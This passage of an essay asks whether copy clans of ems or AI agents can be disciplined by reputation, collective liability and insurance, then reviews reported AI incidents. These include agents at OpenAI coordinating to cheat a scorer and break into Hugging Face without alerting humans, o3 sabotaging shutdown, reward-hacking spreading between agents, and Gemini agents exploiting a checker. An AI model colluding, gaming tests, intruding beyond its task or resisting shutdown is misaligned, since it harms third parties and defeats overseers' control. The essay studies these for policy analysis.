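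A clan might also try to escape its record by changing its name. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm which has been caught cannot start again under a new name. That assumption fits em clans fairly well, since everybody would still recognise their members, but it fits AI agents badly. Hu and colleagues describe operators who could keep a trusted name while replacing the model behind it, drop an agent with a bad reputation and start a new one, or clone a trusted agent and alter the clone. They conclude that reputation cannot work for such agents, and that people should constrain and monitor them in advance instead of rating them afterwards.

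Hu and colleagues' argument is strongest against reputations that belong to single agents. A new instance costs almost nothing, but a new model of the same quality is expensive to train, so a reputation attached to the weights would be harder to discard. They also cite a survey in which most of the agents listed ran on three families of models, so buyers would have few clans to track. Buyers would still need a reliable way to identify an agent's weights, and the operator's prompts and tools can change how the same weights behave.

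### Victims who are not customers

Concern for a good name protects the people whose opinion affects trade. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied the share prices of firms punished by Britain's financial regulators. The regulators announced each penalty once, with full details, so the researchers could separate the cost of the fine from the loss of reputation. The loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine. But firms suffered this loss when their misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. In an earlier version, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported that a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price.

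Many human asset holders would be customers or investors. They would hire lawyers to manage their property, lend money to clans, and own some of the hardware that copies rent. A clan that cheated them would find it harder to borrow. But Hanson expects the human share of wealth to shrink, which would weaken the protection this gives humans. If humans pay only 1% of the clan's premium and nobody else cares what happens to them, the theft of 50 credits from a human costs the clan 2,400 credits instead of 240,000. The clan would still rather prevent that theft. But if the loot went to the clan instead of to one member, the clan would profit from any theft above 2,400 credits.

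Harming humans would lose the clan more business if other buyers took it as a warning about themselves. How seriously they should take it depends on whether clans that rob humans are also more likely to rob ems. A buyer might start with a 1% suspicion that a clan is the type that steals from clients. If that type were twice as likely as others to rob a human, one such robbery would raise the suspicion to only about 2%. If it were a hundred times as likely, the suspicion would rise to about 50%, the same as if the victim had been a client. Buyers know that copies share a character, so the second figure is more plausible for a clan than for a large company. But they may also know that the lawyer is scrupulous with clients and ruthless with everyone else, and some will hire her for that reason.

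Some ems would have a more direct reason to be alarmed. Hanson expects ems to become less flexible with age, until they can't compete for work and have to retire. They would then depend on savings, as the humans do. A working em who saw a clan rob humans of their property could reasonably wonder whether her own savings were safe.

Where neither custom nor fear of this kind protects the victims, the law has to provide the penalty. A column on the economics site VoxEU drew that conclusion from the British evidence and argued that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

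## Can shared liability make a clan police its members?

Shared liability can make a clan police its members if the clan can catch dishonest copies more easily than the state can, and if it would lose more by hiding a fraud than by reporting it. Rulers have long used shared liability to deal with offenders who had vanished or could not pay for the harm they did. A spur who steals in the morning and ends that evening would be both gone and unable to pay.

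### Families, tithings and merchant towns

In many ancient societies, a victim's family could retaliate against any member of the wrongdoer's clan. These rules suited communities that owned property in common, where individuals had little of their own to hand over. Over time, the law shifted to personal responsibility. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* (Lanni, 2017) argues that the Athenians saw collective punishment mainly as a practical deterrent, so the practice did not have to rest on a belief in inherited guilt.

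Under the medieval English system of frankpledge, people belonged to a tithing, a group of ten neighbours who each answered for the good behaviour of the rest. If one of them committed a crime, the group had to bring him to court or pay a fine, according to Tarlton Law Library's *Frankpledge*. The neighbours therefore had a reason to produce the culprit, since doing so spared them the fine. If they had owed it either way, they would have done better to keep quiet.

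Frankpledge also needed a register, so sheriffs held meetings twice a year to check that everyone who should be in a tithing had joined one. According to Cannon's encyclopedia entry *frankpledge*, lords bid for the right to supervise tithings because it brought them power and profit. The system never operated in some parts of England, and it had nearly died out by the fifteenth century.

Greif (2006), in *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange*, describes how shared liability let merchants from distant European towns lend to one another when no impartial court had power over both sides. Under this "community responsibility system", if a Londoner borrowed money in Florence and did not repay it, the Florentine court would ask London's court to compensate the lender. If London's court refused, the Florentine court would seize the goods of any Londoner in Florence. Refusing therefore meant giving up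 trade with Florence, so London's court would pay as long as that trade was worth more than the debt. It then had good reason to pursue the borrower.

The courts on both sides favoured their own merchants. In his fuller account, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, Greif argues that the system worked because of this bias, since a court gave foreigners justice to protect its own community's trade. Such a rule could therefore work even if a copy clan did not care about its clients, but the clients would need a court able to seize something the clan values.

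Lenders also had to know which town a borrower came from, so the towns created ways for merchants to prove their identity. As trade grew, the communities became larger, more numerous and more varied, and the system became less efficient and harder to sustain politically. It was in decline by the late thirteenth century. *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* reports that state courts and personal liability gradually replaced it where political conditions allowed.

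A clan whose members all check leases resembles a small merchant town, since everyone does similar work and benefits from the same reputation. A clan with tax lawyers, divorce lawyers and long-serving company specialists is more like the towns that outgrew the system, and its tax lawyers may object to paying for frauds in a trade they know nothing about.

### Clans that served the state, or resisted it

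The Chinese state relied on clans for centuries. In *The Clan and the Corporation* (2017), Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini compared these clans with Europe's self-governing corporations, such as towns and guilds. Members of a Chinese clan shared an ancestor, and their moral ties to one another made cooperation easy to enforce. Members of a European corporation were mostly unrelated, so they relied more on formal rules and on a morality that extended to strangers. A copy clan resembles a Chinese clan because membership depends on descent and nobody can join or resign.

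Imperial governments required clans to register their members and held the clans collectively responsible for disciplining lawbreakers, according to Chen, Fisman and colleagues (2024), in *The costs and benefits of clan culture*. In return, clan leaders received legal status.

Chen and colleagues then asked how clans affected two disasters under Mao. They measured the strength of each county's clan culture by combining four signs: protected ancestral halls, surviving genealogies, land suited to growing rice, and a location in southern China. In 1955–57, the government made farmers surrender their land and animals to collectives for very little compensation. Many farmers slaughtered their animals instead. *There Will Be Killing* (Chen and Lan, 2016) puts the total loss at 12–15% of the country's draft animals. Chen and colleagues used data from 1952 to 1957 to compare counties before and after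 they collectivised. A county with weak clans (25th percentile) lost about 6.5% more of its animals than one with strong clans (75th percentile).

Strong-clan counties seem to have suffered more than weak-clan counties in the famine of 1959–61. Chen and colleagues estimated the famine's severity by comparing the number of people in the 1990 census born in each year with the normal trend. In weak-clan counties, this measure fell from 0.98 before the famine to 0.74 during it. Their estimate implies that it fell about a third more in strong-clan counties, although reported harvests there were at least as good. The difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

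Cao, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Clans and calamity*, found the opposite. They used genealogies to measure clan density and collected death rates for 1,854 counties. An increase of one standard deviation in clan density went with 1.41 to 1.85 fewer deaths per thousand people in each famine year, or 16–21% of the average rise in mortality. When Chen and colleagues used genealogies alone, their estimate also linked denser clans to fewer deaths, but it was tiny and far from significant. They had allowed for shared influences on counties in the same province, which make a difference between counties weaker evidence. When they treated each county as independent, as Cao and colleagues had, the result became highly significant.

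The two teams also disagree about what clans did. Cao and colleagues found that places with denser clans handed over a smaller share of their grain, and think clans helped peasants resist the state's demands. Chen and colleagues favour the view that clan leaders enforced those demands, first for animals and then for grain. Their evidence that strong-clan provinces kept less grain comes from only 19 provinces and is not statistically significant. They also consider whether the state sent more outsiders to run clan villages. In one such village, Sanbaoli, 220 of the 296 people living there in 1958 had starved by November 1960 under a leader from elsewhere.

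I would not choose between the two famine results on this evidence, and neither study tests collective liability directly. But both explanations depend on a clan's ability to get its members to act together at great personal sacrifice. If a government can ruin a clan's leaders, those leaders have a reason to use their power over members for whatever the government wants. A law that makes a copy clan liable for fraud could also give the clan practice at disciplining members who complain about their hours.

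Mark Weiner, a legal historian, argued in *The Rule of the Clan* (2013) that clans and states compete to provide protection and justice. People depend on their extended families for both where the state is weak, and he thought individual freedom requires a state strong enough to take over that role. A clan would need investigators, records, hearings and punishments to police a million lawyers. A copy with a grievance might then be able to take it only to the clan that caused it.

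Courts can weaken clans in turn. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) finds in a theoretical model that communities and courts tend to support different kinds of transactions, but that courts make communities less able to enforce cooperation. For example, a lawyer has less to fear from expulsion by her clan if she can still make contracts that a court will uphold.

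### When it pays a clan to look, and when it pays to hide

The law professor Daryl Levinson set out the general case for collective sanctions in 2003. He argued that a state may punish a group without thinking all its members are guilty. It does so because the members are well placed to identify and control wrongdoers, and will do so if they face a penalty themselves.

Suppose that 100 lawyers in a clan of a million commit fraud each year, and each fraud costs a client 5,000 credits. The clan could check its members' work for 0.3 credits per copy, or 300,000 credits a year, and prevent 80 of the frauds. This would save clients 400,000 credits, so the checks are worth making. If a state inspector had to spend 3 credits per copy to do the same job, the checks would cost 3 million credits and would not be worthwhile.

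Without liability, and leaving aside its reputation, the clan has no reason to spend the 300,000, because the losses fall on clients. If $p$ is the chance that a court traces a fraud to the clan, $F$ is what the clan then pays, $x$ is the number of frauds that checking prevents and $C$ is the cost of checking, the clan will check when

$$p\,x\,F > C$$

If courts trace half of all frauds and the clan pays only the client's loss, checking saves the clan 0.5 × 80 × 5,000, or 200,000 credits, which is less than the checks cost. Doubling what the clan pays for each traced fraud raises the saving to 400,000 credits, so the clan will check.

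Copies can read one another's work quickly, but a lawyer inspecting her copy's work may overlook a trick that she would have thought reasonable too. AI models are similarly lenient when they judge their own actions. The clan might have to hire some outside inspectors, which would make inspection more expensive.

Liability, like concern for a good name, can also lead a clan to hide the fraud it finds. If the clan seals the records after discovering a fraud, the chance that a court will trace it might drop to 20%. With a penalty of 10,000 credits, hiding the fraud costs the clan 2,000 on average, while reporting it costs the full 10,000. A court could instead charge 5,000 for a reported fraud and 30,000 for a hidden one. Hiding would then cost 6,000 on average, so the clan would do better to report. This works only if the court can tell a fraud the clan hid from one it missed, which requires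 access to the clan's records.

Some collective penalties remove the incentive to be honest. If the whole clan lost its licence to practise over a single fraud, each lawyer would expect to lose hers whatever she did. Even with the checks in place, the clan would have about 20 frauds a year, and if these were independent, the chance of a year without any would be about 2 in a billion. Every member who learned of a fraud would also have a reason to help conceal it, to keep her licence. A penalty that rises with each fraud preserves the incentive to prevent fraud, because preventing one more always reduces the clan's penalty.

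Dillbary and Miceli (2023) point out in *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* that an enforcer chooses the size of the group it punishes as well as the severity of the punishment. If ten copies who share an office split a fine of 10,000 credits, each owes 1,000, which may be more than she has. A million copies would each owe a hundredth of a credit, which gives them no reason to watch their neighbours. A large clan will therefore respond to fines only if somebody manages its pooled money and can pay for inspectors out of what the clan saves in fines. Copies in a small office can notice each other's odd behaviour, so the clan might pay the fine and then dock that office's bonus.

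Dillbary and Miceli also warn that enforcers who punish groups often act out of self-interest or bigotry. The lords who bid to supervise tithings expected to make money from them. Voters would find it easy to dislike a clan of a million identical strangers, and enforcers would be tempted to fine it for its pooled funds.

### Which copy did it?

Members of a tithing could not easily blame a neighbour for their own crime, because the victim might know the culprit's face. Copies share a face, a voice and a signature, so each could blame another. A Brazilian court faced a similar problem with identical twins, in a case that Arbel and colleagues mention. A DNA test could not show which twin had fathered a child, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

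Whether that is a good rule depends on what the copies want. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to find out which twin acted. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna would confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own property to Betty so that no court could seize it. The law could then deter them only by punishing both.

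Copies start out closer to the second pair and may drift towards the first. Lease checkers who restart from one state every morning could sensibly share a penalty. Two specialists who have spent ten years in different companies may care about each other very little, and fining one for the other's fraud could be merely unjust. (Courts could treat copies as one for fraud and still count them separately in competition law.)

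Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean tying an AI's action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification to mean dividing AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals of their own, so that a penalty can affect how those agents behave. They think the law needs both, because the human who sends out an AI often cannot foresee or monitor everything it does. They compare the AI to a shop employee who commits murder. If only the employer were liable, the one person who could easily have prevented the crime would face no penalty.

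Thin identification is hard partly because anyone who uses AIs risks liability for what those AIs do, and so will prefer them to be difficult to trace. Arbel and colleagues note that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

A unique digital key for each copy would help identify it, but copying a mind also copies any key stored in it. Whoever runs the hardware would therefore have to issue a new key for each copy and keep it outside the copy. Logs could then show which copy ran on which machine and what it did there. Clients should not leave these logs with the clan alone, because a clan that can edit them can choose which copy to blame, and it might choose one that was already due to end soon.

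The law could instead make a common fund pay, whichever copy was responsible. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, an AI-run company called an A-corp. Each of its official acts must carry a secure digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant limited permissions to other AIs. If one of them harms somebody, the victim can sue the A-corp without finding out which AI made the decision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that the A-corp's owners would have to record any change of ownership publicly.

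Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to police themselves. The AIs that run an A-corp depend on its resources, so they will share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs, and will audit those they create. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

In Greif and Tabellini's terms, an A-corp is more a corporation than a clan, because its manager could admit an unrelated model with the same aims and exclude a copy whose aims have drifted. One clan's copies might end up in hundreds of A-corps, each liable only for its own members. That would fit the Anna and Betty argument better than making every copy of the same original pay.

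However, a copy who breaks into a client's account has no reason to attach her A-corp's certificate to the theft, so investigators would still need the hardware logs. An A-corp can also pay only what it has. Its managers could move the money elsewhere before a judgment, much as Anna gives hers to Betty, unless courts can reverse such transfers or the law requires a minimum reserve.

The threat of shutdown may not work as a substitute for financial penalties. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all copies of a model share their goals, ending one conversation barely sets those goals back. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Some models therefore seem to mind shutdown less when other copies exist. If so, a court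 that shut down one copy in a million would barely punish them.

Current law has not settled any of this. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that the law places duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules being developed assume a single agent, while businesses already use systems in which one agent divides a task among others built by different companies. If several clans worked on one task, a court would have to decide which was at fault before it could make that clan pay.

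### A fraud that the thief cannot repay

A retired human keeps 5,000 credits in a client account at an office that runs forty spurs of the lawyer. All forty start from the same saved state at nine and share one key to the account. At noon, one of them approves a false invoice. By evening, the money has gone through a company that no longer exists, and the forty spurs have ended as planned, leaving 2 credits each.

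If only the guilty copy is liable, the client recovers almost nothing. Each spur has a 2.5% chance of being the thief, far below the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court usually requires. With perfect logs, the court could identify the thief and award the client her 2 credits. If it made all forty pay, as the Brazilian court did with the twins, it would collect 80 credits.

A spur about to end has little use for 5,000 credits, so the court should ask who benefited. If the money went to the em that the spurs split from, making her liable for their theft would recover it and stop her from using disposable copies as thieves. But she may be innocent, or as unable to pay as the spurs were.

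A liable clan can pay the client in full for 0.005 credits per member. It can also start a hundred copies from that morning's saved state, give them the same work and count how many approve a false invoice. If several do, the fault lies in the saved state, and the clan should stop using it. If none do, the cause is more likely something that happened to the thief that morning. But the clan has a reason to hide a result it dislikes.

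With today's AI models, it makes more sense for the developer to pay, because the copies have no money and the developer can retrain them all at once. But the office in this example gave forty spurs the same key, which no developer could have prevented. If the developer always paid, offices would have less reason to be careful. A court could use the same test to divide the bill, charging the developer more if copies commit the fraud under ordinary instructions and the office more if they do so only with the office's own prompts and permissions. If the developer had released the weights for anyone to download, it could not recall the faulty copies, and the companies running them would have to pay a larger share.

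Hanson has proposed a scheme for humans that could also cover copies. In *Who Vouches For You?*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that the law require everyone to have a "voucher", an insurer for any crimes they might commit. A court would fine a guilty person. If the person did not pay, the voucher would have to, and could then punish its client as their contract allowed. Part of the fine would go to a private bounty hunter who proved the client's guilt.

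Clients could lower their premiums by agreeing to closer monitoring or to harsher punishments, including prison or exile. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes this as a trade-off between preventing crime beforehand and deterring it through fear of punishment. An em at subsistence would have little choice, because she could not afford a high premium and would have to give up privacy or accept severe penalties.

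In the forty spurs case, the voucher would pay the retired client. The voucher could not punish a spur that had already ended, so it would have insisted on a contract with the em they split from, or on separate keys, before the spurs started. The bounty hunter makes a cover-up harder because he is paid to expose a fraud that the clan and the voucher would both prefer to keep quiet.

| Who is liable | What the retired client gets | Who has a reason to prevent the fraud | Main weakness |
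|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | 2 credits, if logs identify her | The copy, but she has almost nothing to lose | She cannot pay |
| The clan | 5,000 | The clan's managers | They may hide frauds |
| The developer | 5,000 | Whoever can retrain the model | Users may become careless |
| A voucher | 5,000 | The insurer, through its contract | Many copies may fail together |

The last weakness could make vouchers expensive. If each of a million unrelated humans had a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a 5,000-credit fraud in a year, the insurer would expect to pay out 500,000 credits, or half a credit per client. It would rarely need more than 650,000, because independent frauds average out. But copies may all have the same hidden flaw. A 1% chance each year that some new temptation leads a tenth of them to commit fraud would add 5 million credits to the expected cost, raising the premium from 0.5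 to 5.5 credits. The insurer would also need access to 500 million credits in case it happened.

A clan could not insure itself against this risk, because it would lose its clients just when it had to pay them. An outside voucher could spread the risk by insuring many clans, and it would probably charge more per copy for a very large clan. That would give employers a reason to hire lawyers copied from several originals.

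The scheme also has to catch copies without a voucher. In *Self-Set Legal Liability*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines everyone carrying an electronic tag that identifies their voucher. Anyone without a voucher would need to be assigned one, he writes in another post, *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*. Data centres could check copies for a voucher before starting them, which would be easier than stopping people in the street. But a clan could move to a country that does not check. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" with limited liability and no need for human shareholders, according to Pearson's *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (2026). If the forty spurs had worked for such a company and it held only 100 credits, the client would have lost the other 4,900. Arbel and colleagues think a large country could discourage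 such moves by denying AIs without an accountable owner access to its markets and computing power.

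## Do groups of AI agents police one another in practice?

Groups of AI agents do police one another, but a large group of copies at OpenAI mostly enforced rules that helped it cheat. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing together broke the rules of their tests, and more than half of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, so they came close to being a working copy clan. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

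### What the OpenAI agents did for each other

The most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves is METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and used Sol for most of the reading. They warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Because Sol had taken part in the events, they also could not rule out that it had misled them.

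OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a separate hacking exercise, but many of the exercises were impossible. One stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could read it, and within hours more than 50 were posting on the same message board. Over the next five days, agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents were looking for a general way to get the automatic scorer to accept a cheat.

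The first agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a larger computing budget. The newcomer took over the first agent's work, became the main organiser, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents.

The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. Each file or project could have an "owner" in charge of it, and agents used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to tell them not to do something. In one team, only the owner was allowed to update a certain file. When the file disappeared and the owner stopped answering, a team-mate with a spare copy wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up what another agent had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown,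 and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a message in which one agent complained that another had ignored requests to pause.

Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a key under its name, which others could use to check that later messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

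### Promises and sacrifices

Some agents risked failing their own exercise to learn something useful to the others. An experiment might crash an agent's machine or make its exercise unwinnable, so recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left. One volunteer got permission to proceed only on the condition that it accept "permadeath". After another volunteer failed to report back, the others warned everyone not to repeat its experiment.

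Agents also pressed each other to keep promises. One agreed to a risky experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another told it that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would save hundreds, adding "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. It apparently did so, although the investigators are not certain.

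Many of the agents that made these sacrifices had little to lose. Agents that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating believed the scorer would notice this in their records and fail them whatever they did. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own chance of passing might already be close to zero. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, then cancelled minutes before submitting its work because it thought it had a good chance of passing and did not want to endanger that.

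The agents were also mistaken about what they had to lose. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

### Who refused

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in all. Sol classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

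Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged the problem and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR and Redwood Research describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious. A second decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the third agent obeyed.

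That veto on deceiving a researcher is the clearest case of one agent holding another to an ethical standard that came from outside the group. However, the agent that issued it appears, from its name, to be the one that found the first way into Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents used that method to break into the company.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anybody and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in a log. A clan of lawyers that behaved like this would report a theft to one another without telling the client.

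### Why did they cooperate?

The agents had a problem in common. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. A general trick would help every agent that was stuck, so sharing discoveries made sense. But an agent that ended its own run could not use what the others learned from it. A common goal explains such a sacrifice only if the agent wanted some agent to pass, even if it did not pass itself.

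Training may explain more. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up a task and communicate, and believes the unauthorised communication began when agents carried this habit into settings where they were supposed to work alone. Severe cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. A habit of collaboration would also explain why agents so readily took orders from one another. In one case, an agent paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. If training had rewarded whole teams for their joint results, it might have encouraged sacrifice too, but METR and Redwood Research did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

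Copies also have a reason to cooperate if each expects the others to choose as it does. The investigators' published excerpts do not contain this argument. The agents write about peers, a team and a collective, and they use "exact duplicate" to mean an agent with the same exercise. The excerpts are a tiny part of the record, so this is only weak evidence about the agents' motives. In Perrault and Wilder's simulations, Sol almost never accepted its own shutdown for the sake of a fork. This also suggests that kinship was not the main motive, although most of the agents at OpenAI ran on a different model.

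Being copies may also have helped the agents communicate. They often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, even when a message seemed to lack the necessary context. METR and Redwood Research suggest this may be because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks.

A fourth possibility is that the agents hardly distinguished themselves from one another. A model reads its own notes and another agent's messages as text in the same context, so it might continue any plan it finds there, whoever wrote it. This could explain why agents adopted each other's goals, but it cannot fully explain their behavior, because they also chose names, kept separate mailboxes and worried about impostors. The agent that tried to delay its experiment knew that it was about to lose its own budget.

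Vaid (2026) tested this more directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by showing agents the same cheat, presented either as a team-mate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was presented as a team-mate's, and 72 of 84 when it was presented as their own. The agents therefore distinguished between themselves and others, and were slightly more willing to copy others.

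Shared goals and training to collaborate are probably enough to explain most of what happened. We can't be certain from this incident alone, because there was no similar group of unrelated models to compare it with. But instances of Sol joined a board where the great majority of instances were of another model, so agents did not need identical weights to cooperate.

### One cheat and a team of copies

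Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out how cheating spreads. The first 14 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so each team consisted of copies. The agents received programming problems that each included one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, while a cheat could write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

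In most team experiments, agents could read a record of their team-mates' earlier code, and the record often showed whether the system had accepted that code. The table's results for Luna come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by team-mates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
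| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a team-mate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the opening round, before they could read any of their team-mates' work. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Many agents apparently took this description of the system as permission to exploit it.

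The AI reviewer was another copy of Luna, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a copy can inspect another copy's work strictly, at least when inspection is its only job and the offence is easy to see in the code. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. A clan that sends its members the details of every fraud it catches might therefore teach some of them how to commit one. Describing the offence without showing how it worked would be safer, although Vaid did not test this.

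Warnings from honest team-mates worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In an experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning, 12 cheated, and after two, 2 did. The warnings had to be in the team's chat to work. When an honest agent left a note in the record explaining why it had stopped, it made almost no difference.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. All 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem, so the cheating did not always last.

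The effect of seeing an accepted cheat lasted longer within a single conversation. When agents had seen one and then received a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. This supports restarting copies often, although Menon and colleagues found that some models pick up drift from a predecessor's record.

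Other models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If a clan's original behaves this way, one bad example may do very little harm. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a clan's honesty in one setting does not guarantee its honesty in another. All of Vaid's own tasks were programming problems, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

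### When nobody is in charge of safety

A group of copies can cause harm even if none of them is trying to cheat. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below \$1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

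The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An employer cannot predict how a team will behave from the behaviour of a single copy, or from how the team did on a different task.

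Each programmer had a narrow assignment and tended to stay within it. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the recommender results less well, and the link was consistent for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern of behavior diffusion of responsibility. They add that keeping to an assignment is often sensible, since an agent that interferes with everything can also be dangerous.

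They then tried to make the teams safer. In one version, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change anybody's code. In another, the manager first wrote a document setting out what safety required. Across the models, the sepsis results compared with those of an ordinary team as follows:

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
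|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 points |
| A safety document | 15 points |
| A safety lead | 26 points |
| Both the document and the lead | 32 points |

The lead alone had uneven results with two of the five models, and the combination was the most reliable. Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably close it either.

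That last failure matters for shared liability. A law could make a million lawyers answerable for each other's frauds, and each might still treat catching them as somebody else's job. The clan would need to assign a copy to look for fraud, with the power to stop it. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, the only model with detailed results in the main text, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team made the proposals more ethical than a single agent's.

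### The mathematicians who objected

In an experiment by Google DeepMind, some agents tried to stop their peers from cheating. According to *Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter, the company gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. It forbade cheating and told the agents that the organisers would detect it. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library of successful proofs.

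In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One of them then discovered a flaw in the automatic checker. The agents shared the exploit through the library and private messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 past the checker.

Nine of the agents cheated without hesitating, and five resisted at first but gave in. Another 24 refused and protested, and the remaining 62 never learned about the trick. Nearly two-thirds of the 38 agents that knew about it therefore opposed the cheating. All 100 ran on the same model, so copies can behave very differently after less than two hours of separate experience.

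One objector filed bug reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and said it would prove nothing more until they restored integrity. Another posted "This conference is a sham!" on the public board. A third asked the organisers to take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested repairs to the checker.

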